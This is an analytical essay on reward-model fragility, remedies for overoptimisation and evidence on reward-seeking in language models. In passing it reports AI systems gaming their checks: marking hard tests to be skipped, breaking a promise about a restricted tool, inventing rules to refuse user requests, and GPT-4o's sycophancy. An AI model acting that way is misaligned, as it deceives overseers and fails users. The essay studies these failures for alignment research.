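Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace some of the fragility to the Bradley–Terry loss. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, h, and its output layer computes the score as a weighted sum, w · h. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected scores grows. One way to widen the gap is to increase the ℓ2 norm (length) of h for some responses. Hong and colleagues found that these norms spread out during training and became unstable on unfamiliar responses, which can then get extreme scores.

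The proposed remedy adds a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't sum to zero. A batch with scores of 9, −1 and −2 sums to 6, so the penalty pushes against the outlier. Scores of 9 and −9 would incur no penalty, so the rule doesn't limit how far scores can spread, but it did reduce the spread in practice. Forcing every h to have the same length worked worse than the ordinary loss, which suggests that the length also carries useful information.

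On RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs at three levels of difficulty, the strongest penalty tested raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7%. Accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. This may still be a good trade, because Hong and colleagues cite evidence that the quality of the trained policy is most closely related to accuracy on hard pairs and almost unrelated to accuracy on easy pairs.

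Policy training used a milder penalty. The resulting policy had a win rate of 9.02% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as judge and adjusts for length, compared with 8.41% for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Its responses were 39% shorter on average. In a separate experiment with a gold model, the gold reward kept rising in the second half of training, whereas it stalled with the ordinary loss. The penalty appears to reduce padding, but these tests did not include a search for responses that exploit the new reward model.

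### Letting a reward model find its own failures

Adv-RM needs a reference model to identify bad responses. REFORM, from *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), instead relies on the policy that generates them. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, it trains a policy on comparisons with the labels reversed, so that the policy tends to generate responses people would reject. At each token, it takes the policy's most likely candidates and picks one that has a high reward-model score and keeps the text fluent. To find good responses that the reward model underrates, it uses a normally trained policy and favours candidates with low scores.

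REFORM does this only for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work suggests have the most influence on what the reward model learns. It keeps the new responses that the reward model ranks wrongly, adds them to the training data with the correct ranking, and retrains the model.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained models on responses with added padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. These models lost less accuracy on average, though they did slightly worse with capital letters. Accuracy on unmodified pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. In a later version, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45% across several models.

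The four test changes were not part of the training method, so the result is some evidence of transfer. But another language model wrote them without optimising them against the repaired reward model. REFORM also assumes that the reversed policy writes bad responses and the normal policy writes good ones. Both policies learn from the same comparisons as the reward model, so a consistent human mistake in those comparisons would also cause errors in REFORM. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim universal robustness and suggest that people could check the generated examples.

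### Editing the output layer

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, repair a reward model without training it. They start from pairs in which it prefers an exploitative response to a good one. For each type of exploit, they subtract the good response's h from the exploitative one's and average the results, which gives a direction in the space of h. They then reduce the weight that the output layer puts on that direction:

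new w = w − α × (the part of w along the exploit directions).

For example, a reward model might score two features, substance and confident tone, with weights w = (2, 1.5). A good response with h = (2, 0) scores 4.0, and an exploitative one with h = (1.5, 1) scores 4.5. The direction from the good response to the exploitative one is (−0.5, 1), and the component of w along it is (−0.2, 0.4). Subtracting the whole component (α = 1) gives w = (2.2, 1.1), and both responses score 4.4. Subtracting 1.5 times the component (α = 1.5) gives w = (2.3, 0.9), and the good response wins by 4.60 to 4.35. This is probably why the best α was above 1 for all eight reward models in the study.

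The test set has 1,203 pairs covering 13 types of exploit, such as invented legal authority or missing caveats. In the new pairs on law, policy and compliance, lawyers wrote or revised the good responses, and GPT-5-mini added one flaw to each while preserving its length and structure. On the types of exploit that the edit targeted, the paper reports that the reward models preferred the good response more often by an average of 21.1 percentage points, but its results for individual models range from 15 to 36 points and average 24. On the other types, three of the eight models got worse by 0.4 to 1.9 points, although the paper's text describes an improvement for all eight.

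Editing a reward model to remove a direction needs few examples and adds no computation when scoring. But the edit can remove only directions that someone has already identified, and a direction may also carry legitimate information, such as a confident tone where one is appropriate. Nobody has yet reported what happens when a policy trains against one of these edited models. The policy might find a different direction to exploit.

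### Limiting the policy and relabelling its responses

Developers can leave the reward model's errors in place and use a KL penalty to keep the policy away from them. The penalty has much the same effect as stopping training early, but developers can use it without knowing what the errors are, so it can supplement other remedies, as it did with ensembles.

New human labels allow the policy to move further from its starting point. After a round of training, people compare responses from the current policy, and the developer trains a new reward model on these comparisons. If the policy has learned to write responses that the old reward model overrates, the new comparisons will include them.

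In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of RLHF, each adding comparisons on 1,000 prompts. A gold model with 7 billion parameters provided the labels, the policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had diverged about 200 nats from the original policy. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold reward stayed positive even at high divergence by the fourth round. Most methods gained little after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained.

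Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest comparisons still gave a large improvement over the first round with the same number of comparisons, so the benefit comes partly from labelling current responses. The small datasets may exaggerate the value of combining rounds. Reward models in the study by Gao and colleagues needed about 2,000 comparisons, and even the combined data passes that number only after the second round.

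Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long training had made its responses less varied, which left a better reward model less to select from. Starting from a mixture of earlier policies' weights gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover. A new reward model therefore doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already learned to exploit an old one.

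Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, but with reward models of 160 million weights, taking the lowest score came close to combining all the comparisons. Those models are very small by current standards, and the gold model labelled every response consistently, whereas people may approve a convincing wrong answer again in each round.

### Tests against new attacks

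When a defence is tested only against the attack used in its training, a low success rate may mean that training removed the model's errors, or only the errors that this attack can find. Suppose a reward model overrates 100 patterns of response and the attack can find ten of them. Training on those ten reduces the attack's success rate to zero but leaves the other 90. A policy trained against the reward model may search differently from the attack and find one of those.

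The reward model trained on inserted sentences had a failure rate of only 0.03% on that attack, but contextual swaps succeeded 97.7% of the time when Tamber and colleagues tried them. Testing only inserted sentences would have made the model look almost perfectly robust. Similarly, Adv-RM's attack failed after two rounds, but this shows only that the repaired models resist that attack. Tamber and colleagues note that Adv-RM's developers did not test those models against standard attacks.

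Training a new policy against the repaired reward model is a better test, because the policy adapts to the remaining errors. This kind of test supports both Adv-RM and combined adversarial training, though only for the amount of training in those experiments. A convincing test would also include adaptive attacks, which defeated many defences for image classifiers, and would judge the policy against a ground truth that does not share the reward model's errors.

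### How the remedies compare

The effects in the table come from different models and measures, so their sizes can't be ranked.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Measured effect | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with the lowest score or a variance penalty | Errors specific to one reward model | No overoptimisation up to best-of-12,500 | Errors that all members share |
| Adv-RM | No training examples of overrated bad responses | Two to three times as many training steps before reward hacking | Errors shared with the reference model; triples the compute |
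| Combined adversarial training | Sensitivity to edits and inserted text | Policy preferred by 46% to 40% at β = 0.02 | Contextual swaps still succeed 97% of the time |
| Sum-to-zero penalty | Extreme scores on unfamiliar responses | Hard pairs up 8 points, responses 39% shorter | Easy pairs down 6.5 points; no test against a search |
| REFORM | Misranked variants of training responses | 35–45% average improvement in robustness | Errors in the original comparisons |
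| HARVE | Known features that exploits rely on | 15 to 36 points on targeted exploits | Unknown exploits; no test in policy training |
| KL penalty | Policy moves too far from the starting policy | Prevents overoptimisation if strong enough | Also limits real improvement |
| Relabelling | Comparisons don't cover the current policy's responses | Gold reward stays positive at high divergence | Little gain after three rounds; mistakes by raters |

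Reward models are exploitable for different reasons, so developers can combine remedies, such as an ensemble, a small KL penalty and regular relabelling. None of these corrects mistakes that human or model labellers make consistently.

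## Does fragile classification make learned supervision unreliable?

Developers use learned scorers to train and check language models, so an error in a scorer can become an error in the model it supervises. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI divides an alignment method into a main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems, which train or check it. An exploitable main system might be tolerable if its aims were right. FAR.AI worries more about exploitable helpers, because their errors can affect what the main system learns to do. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) give a more general reason to expect such errors. They write that developers train and test learned systems on particular cases, and that no short patch to the code can make these systems error-free.

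Neither work numbers the steps, but the argument needs four premises:

1. Learned scorers give high scores to some bad outputs.
2. Training can reach those outputs.
3. Training reaches them while developers still want real improvement.
4. Nobody corrects the scorer in time.

If any one of these is false, a fragile scorer can still train a good model.

### Does capability cure fragility?

Some current scorers clearly overrate bad outputs, including the reward model that rated gibberish above GPT-5's answers. Such errors might disappear as scorers become more capable. FAR.AI researchers tested this possibility on Go programs, which they expected to be unusually hard to exploit because they are built to beat opponents who look for their mistakes, and the best ones also search many moves ahead.

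*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained only to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. According to FAR.AI, the opponent needed less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of games against a superhuman version. Searching further ahead made KataGo harder to exploit, but the attack could still work when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs for superhuman play. The exploit also worked on two other Go programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. The opponent made only legal moves, and the rules of Go determined the winner, so these results don't depend on a perturbation budget or on anyone's judgement of a label.

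The exploit works because KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a closed loop. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the exploit was under way, and KataGo gradually became immune to the original opponent. The researchers then trained that opponent further against the repaired program, and it began to win again, although each increase in its win rate took more compute than before. They thought that much more adversarial training might make KataGo require too much compute to exploit.

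*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports attacks on later versions of KataGo, which had more than twice as much of this training as a version from May 2023. New opponents beat both the strongest network from the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. One won 91% of games against the 2023 network without using loops, by finding positions in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones. KataGo examined 512 positions per move in that test, and searching further weakened this attack faster than it weakened the loop attacks. A human expert could replicate the attacks.

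Superhuman average play therefore did not remove the exploitable errors, and training against one exploit left others in place. A Go program chooses moves and a reward model judges finished text, so we can't use these win rates to estimate how often a reward model would fail. But the opponent learned by reinforcement learning against a frozen network, which is an important similarity to reward-model training. The increase in compute needed for the attack is also relevant, because a policy in training has limited compute.

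FAR.AI acknowledges that more capable models are often more robust. Pretraining helps image classifiers, for example, and part of KataGo's weakness may be a lack of capability, since it struggles with positions that require careful counting. In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. Its definition of "solved" only requires that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These subjective estimates imply an 80% chance that developers would have to train the first transformative systems with helper models that aren't robust.

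### Which errors can training reach?

An attacker who can edit text freely can construct any response, including one that no policy would produce, but a policy in training gets scores only for the responses it samples.

The number of samples limits which errors can affect training. Suppose a policy writes one type of overrated response once in ten million samples. A run with two million samples, like the one by Ziegler and colleagues, would have an 18% chance of including one. Modern runs can be far larger. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) cites a run for a model called Beam that used more than 100 million samples. A run of that size would include about ten of these responses, and each would push the policy towards writing more of them.

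Training can also reach much rarer responses if it can build them up in stages. An exploit might have three unusual features that each appear independently in 1% of responses, so that all three appear together in one response in a million. If each feature raises the score by itself, training makes all three more common, and the combination soon stops being rare. If only the complete combination scores well, the policy has to produce it by chance before training can reinforce it. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5 seems closer to the second case, because the shortened versions that researchers tested scored badly. Ordinary training would be unlikely to find it.

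The exploits that policies found in the experiments with maths scorers and reasoning judges were much simpler. One policy wrote a single harmless sentence and stopped, and another invented a rule that forbade the user's request. Both responses were fluent, and a language model could plausibly have written either before training. Premise 2 is therefore well supported for errors close to a policy's normal outputs, but much less so for errors found only by free search.

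This limits what an attack success rate can show about training. The rate can overstate the danger by counting texts that no policy would write, or understate it, as with the maths scorer that resisted a gradient search and then gave full marks to an empty opening sentence.

The risk of exploitation also depends on the form of supervision. FAR.AI rates this risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward, but low to medium for imitation learning, where a model copies demonstrations and has little incentive to exploit a scorer. However, the performance of imitation learning levels off at around the human level. A detector, such as a classifier that flags dishonest answers, comes under the same optimisation pressure as a reward model once developers use its output as a training signal.

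### Is there still improvement to gain?

An overrated response does little harm if it appears only after the policy is good enough, because developers can stop training at that point. Premise 3 is therefore about timing, and the evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not overoptimise sooner than a smaller one, but Liu and colleagues found that a policy with 8 billion weights could fool a judge with 120 billion.

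These results may concern different kinds of error. The invented rules fooled both the judge used in training and the stronger judge used to check the results, whereas Gao and colleagues' gold model could reveal only those proxy errors that it did not share. The comparison of policy sizes gives some reassurance about errors specific to one scorer, but almost none about errors that a scorer shares with whatever checks it.

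Developers have also increased the amount of optimisation. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining on balance, and that large runs use more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks, with about a million training environments. These figures cover all reinforcement learning, including tasks where a program checks the answer, so they don't measure the pressure on learned scorers alone.

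How much improvement developers still want depends on the task. A little training may be enough to give a model a polite tone or a consistent format. Answering questions that human raters can't check requires much more improvement, and a scorer trained on those raters' choices is more likely to contain errors. Premise 3 is most plausible for these tasks.

### Can developers correct the scorer in time?

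Developers can sometimes correct a scorer before its errors do much damage. FAR.AI is concerned that a policy may find errors faster than people can correct them, or learn to deceive people instead.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

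This can happen even when the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose the total reward is the primary score plus w times the score from user ratings, and consider two replies with invented scores.

| Reply | Primary score | User-rating score | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Flattering | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Doubling the weight on user ratings gives the policy more reward for the flattering reply than for the honest one, even though the primary signal still scores the honest reply higher.

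OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. Its automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Trials with a small number of users also went well. OpenAI normally measures such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had added to the reward, so the trials may have had the same error as the reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trials had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

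The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This supports premise 4 up to the point of release, since neither the training process nor the tests corrected the error. OpenAI reversed the update within about five days of release. It describes user feedback only as a likely contributor, and has not published an experiment that separates the effect of that feedback from the effect of the other changes. Flattery is easy to recognise once people see enough of it, so a persuasive factual error might go uncorrected for much longer.

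OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when the measurements look good. The second change could also stop failures that no test measures.

Developers can also correct a scorer during training by collecting new human comparisons of the current policy's responses. This reduced overoptimisation in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues but brought little further gain after three rounds. Lambert describes modern training as many rounds in which a reward model or LLM judge scores newly generated responses. If the scorer stays the same in every round, its errors remain even though the responses are new.

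### Exact checks

For some tasks, developers can replace the learned scorer with a program. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the program might compare a final answer with a known solution or run a model's code against a set of tests. The reward is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. A program that checks for the number 42 won't reward an answer that consists only of a colon. If the program works correctly, premise 1 is false for the property it checks.

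The property that an exact check verifies may still differ from what developers want. A model can reach the correct number through faulty reasoning, and code can pass a set of tests without working properly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that learns to mark difficult tests so that the testing software skips them. If a program would fail three tests out of ten and the model marks those three, the software accurately reports no failures, even though the program doesn't work properly.

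Exact checks also cover only some tasks. A program can verify a sum, but it can't reliably judge whether a history essay is fair. Lambert's lecture lists RLVR alongside supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences as methods that developers use today. Exact checks reduce the number of tasks that depend on learned scores, but the remaining tasks are often the hardest to judge.

### Turner's objection

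The alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to the assumption that a trained model will look for inputs that fool its grader. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner argues that a robust grader is extremely hard to build and unnecessary.

In one of Turner's examples, an AI's only goal is to maximise the number of diamonds that an extremely smart person expects its plans to produce. This gives it an incentive to find plans that the person overrates. An AI whose goal is to produce actual diamonds has no such incentive, because a plan that merely looks good produces no extra diamonds. If training can give a model the second kind of goal, the grader has to guide the model's learning, but it doesn't have to withstand a deliberate search for its errors.

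This objection is right that a reward model only needs to be accurate on the responses that training samples, a much smaller set than all possible text. The model can overrate gibberish without affecting training if the policy never writes it.

But training itself is a search, whatever goals the model has. In the earlier arithmetic example, the policy was only a list of three probabilities, with no goals, and optimisation still moved it towards the overrated wrong answer.

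A flawed scorer can also give a model the wrong goal. If a reward model consistently scores confident answers above correct ones, training might produce a model that aims to sound confident. Such a model could do harm without trying to fool its grader. Defenders of Turner's view can reply that a goal need not be perfect to be good enough, since people with slightly different values can still want much the same things. The main question is then how close the learned goal comes to the intended one, which depends partly on the scorer's errors during training.

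### Evidence on reward-seeking

Turner's objection also depends on what kind of goal training produces. A model can score well throughout training without representing reward at all, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Turner's earlier work on this point. The paper uses "reward-seeking" for the opposite tendency, in which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

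Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that optimises for its grader's approval behaves just like one that optimises for doing the task properly when the grader rewards that. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed models' beliefs about the grader.

1. They wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, which stated that the grader rewards one feature and another authority prefers its opposite. In one set, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while the developer preferred for-loops.
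2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each used list comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate(grader prefers the feature, developer prefers the opposite) − rate(developer prefers the feature, grader prefers the opposite).

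If the first copy used list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer instead would have a negative gap. The researchers did not simply state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise this as a test and respond to what it thinks the tester wants.

They applied the method to several checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap tended to grow during training. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU law, changed comparatively little, so the models were not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

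In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it needed that tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards task completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before seeing any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87% of the time. The early checkpoint's rate before seeing them was far higher than either of its rates in the table, possibly because all the documents drew attention to honesty. Training therefore mainly changed how much the model's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader.

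Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models with known tendencies. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whether the researchers had trained a model to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards. This version had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similar version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less.

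A model that reasons about its grader may also need fewer samples to find an exploit. The earlier calculation assumed that a policy writes overrated responses only by chance, but a reward-seeking model could work out what the scorer is likely to overrate and write that. Correcting the scorer might also help less, because, as Højmark and colleagues warn, training against bad behaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what earns reward in that situation, and not how strongly it seeks reward.

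However, the researchers had told the models what the grader rewarded, so the experiments don't show models searching for errors in a scorer. Following the grader's preference for list comprehensions exploits nothing, because they are no worse than for-loops, though the broken promises are more serious. The checkpoints also had no safety training, unlike the o3 that OpenAI released, and the upward trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others.

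The effect may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication attempt from a course project, found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR.

Differences in training could explain why. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Reasoning about the grader can earn reward in every environment, while a trick specific to one environment earns reward only there. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) provides a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If o3's training was more varied than Olmo's, the hypothesis about variety would fit both results, but neither experiment tested it.

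Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could favour goals other than reward on the current task, and that these related goals may be just as plausible. A test for reward-seeking alone might miss some of them.

Other evidence supports Turner's more hopeful view. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits can improve behaviour across dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the areas covered in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. We would expect this if training can instil good goals that generalise. But a reward-seeking model might also do well on such benchmarks if it inferred what they reward, so we can't tell from benchmark scores alone which kind of goal a model has learned.

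### Which conclusion survives

The fragility of classifiers does not show that all learned supervision is unreliable. The argument for that conclusion depends on all four premises, and evidence of fragility supports only the first. Optimising a policy against a learned reward often improves the policy before further optimisation makes it worse, and a moderate amount may be all a developer needs.

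When developers optimise a policy heavily against a fixed learned scorer, a rising score stops being good evidence of improvement unless they check the policy against something that doesn't share the scorer's errors. This narrower conclusion holds even if Turner is right about the goals of well-trained models, because training selects for high scores whether or not the policy seeks reward, though reward-seeking would make the problem worse.

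The conclusion applies most strongly to long reinforcement learning runs on tasks that people find hard to judge, where new human labels may repeat the old mistakes and no program can check the answer. It applies only weakly to best-of-n sampling with a small n, and to tasks where an exact check covers most of what developers care about. The same reward model, with the same rate of failure under attack, could therefore provide reliable supervision for one developer but not for another.
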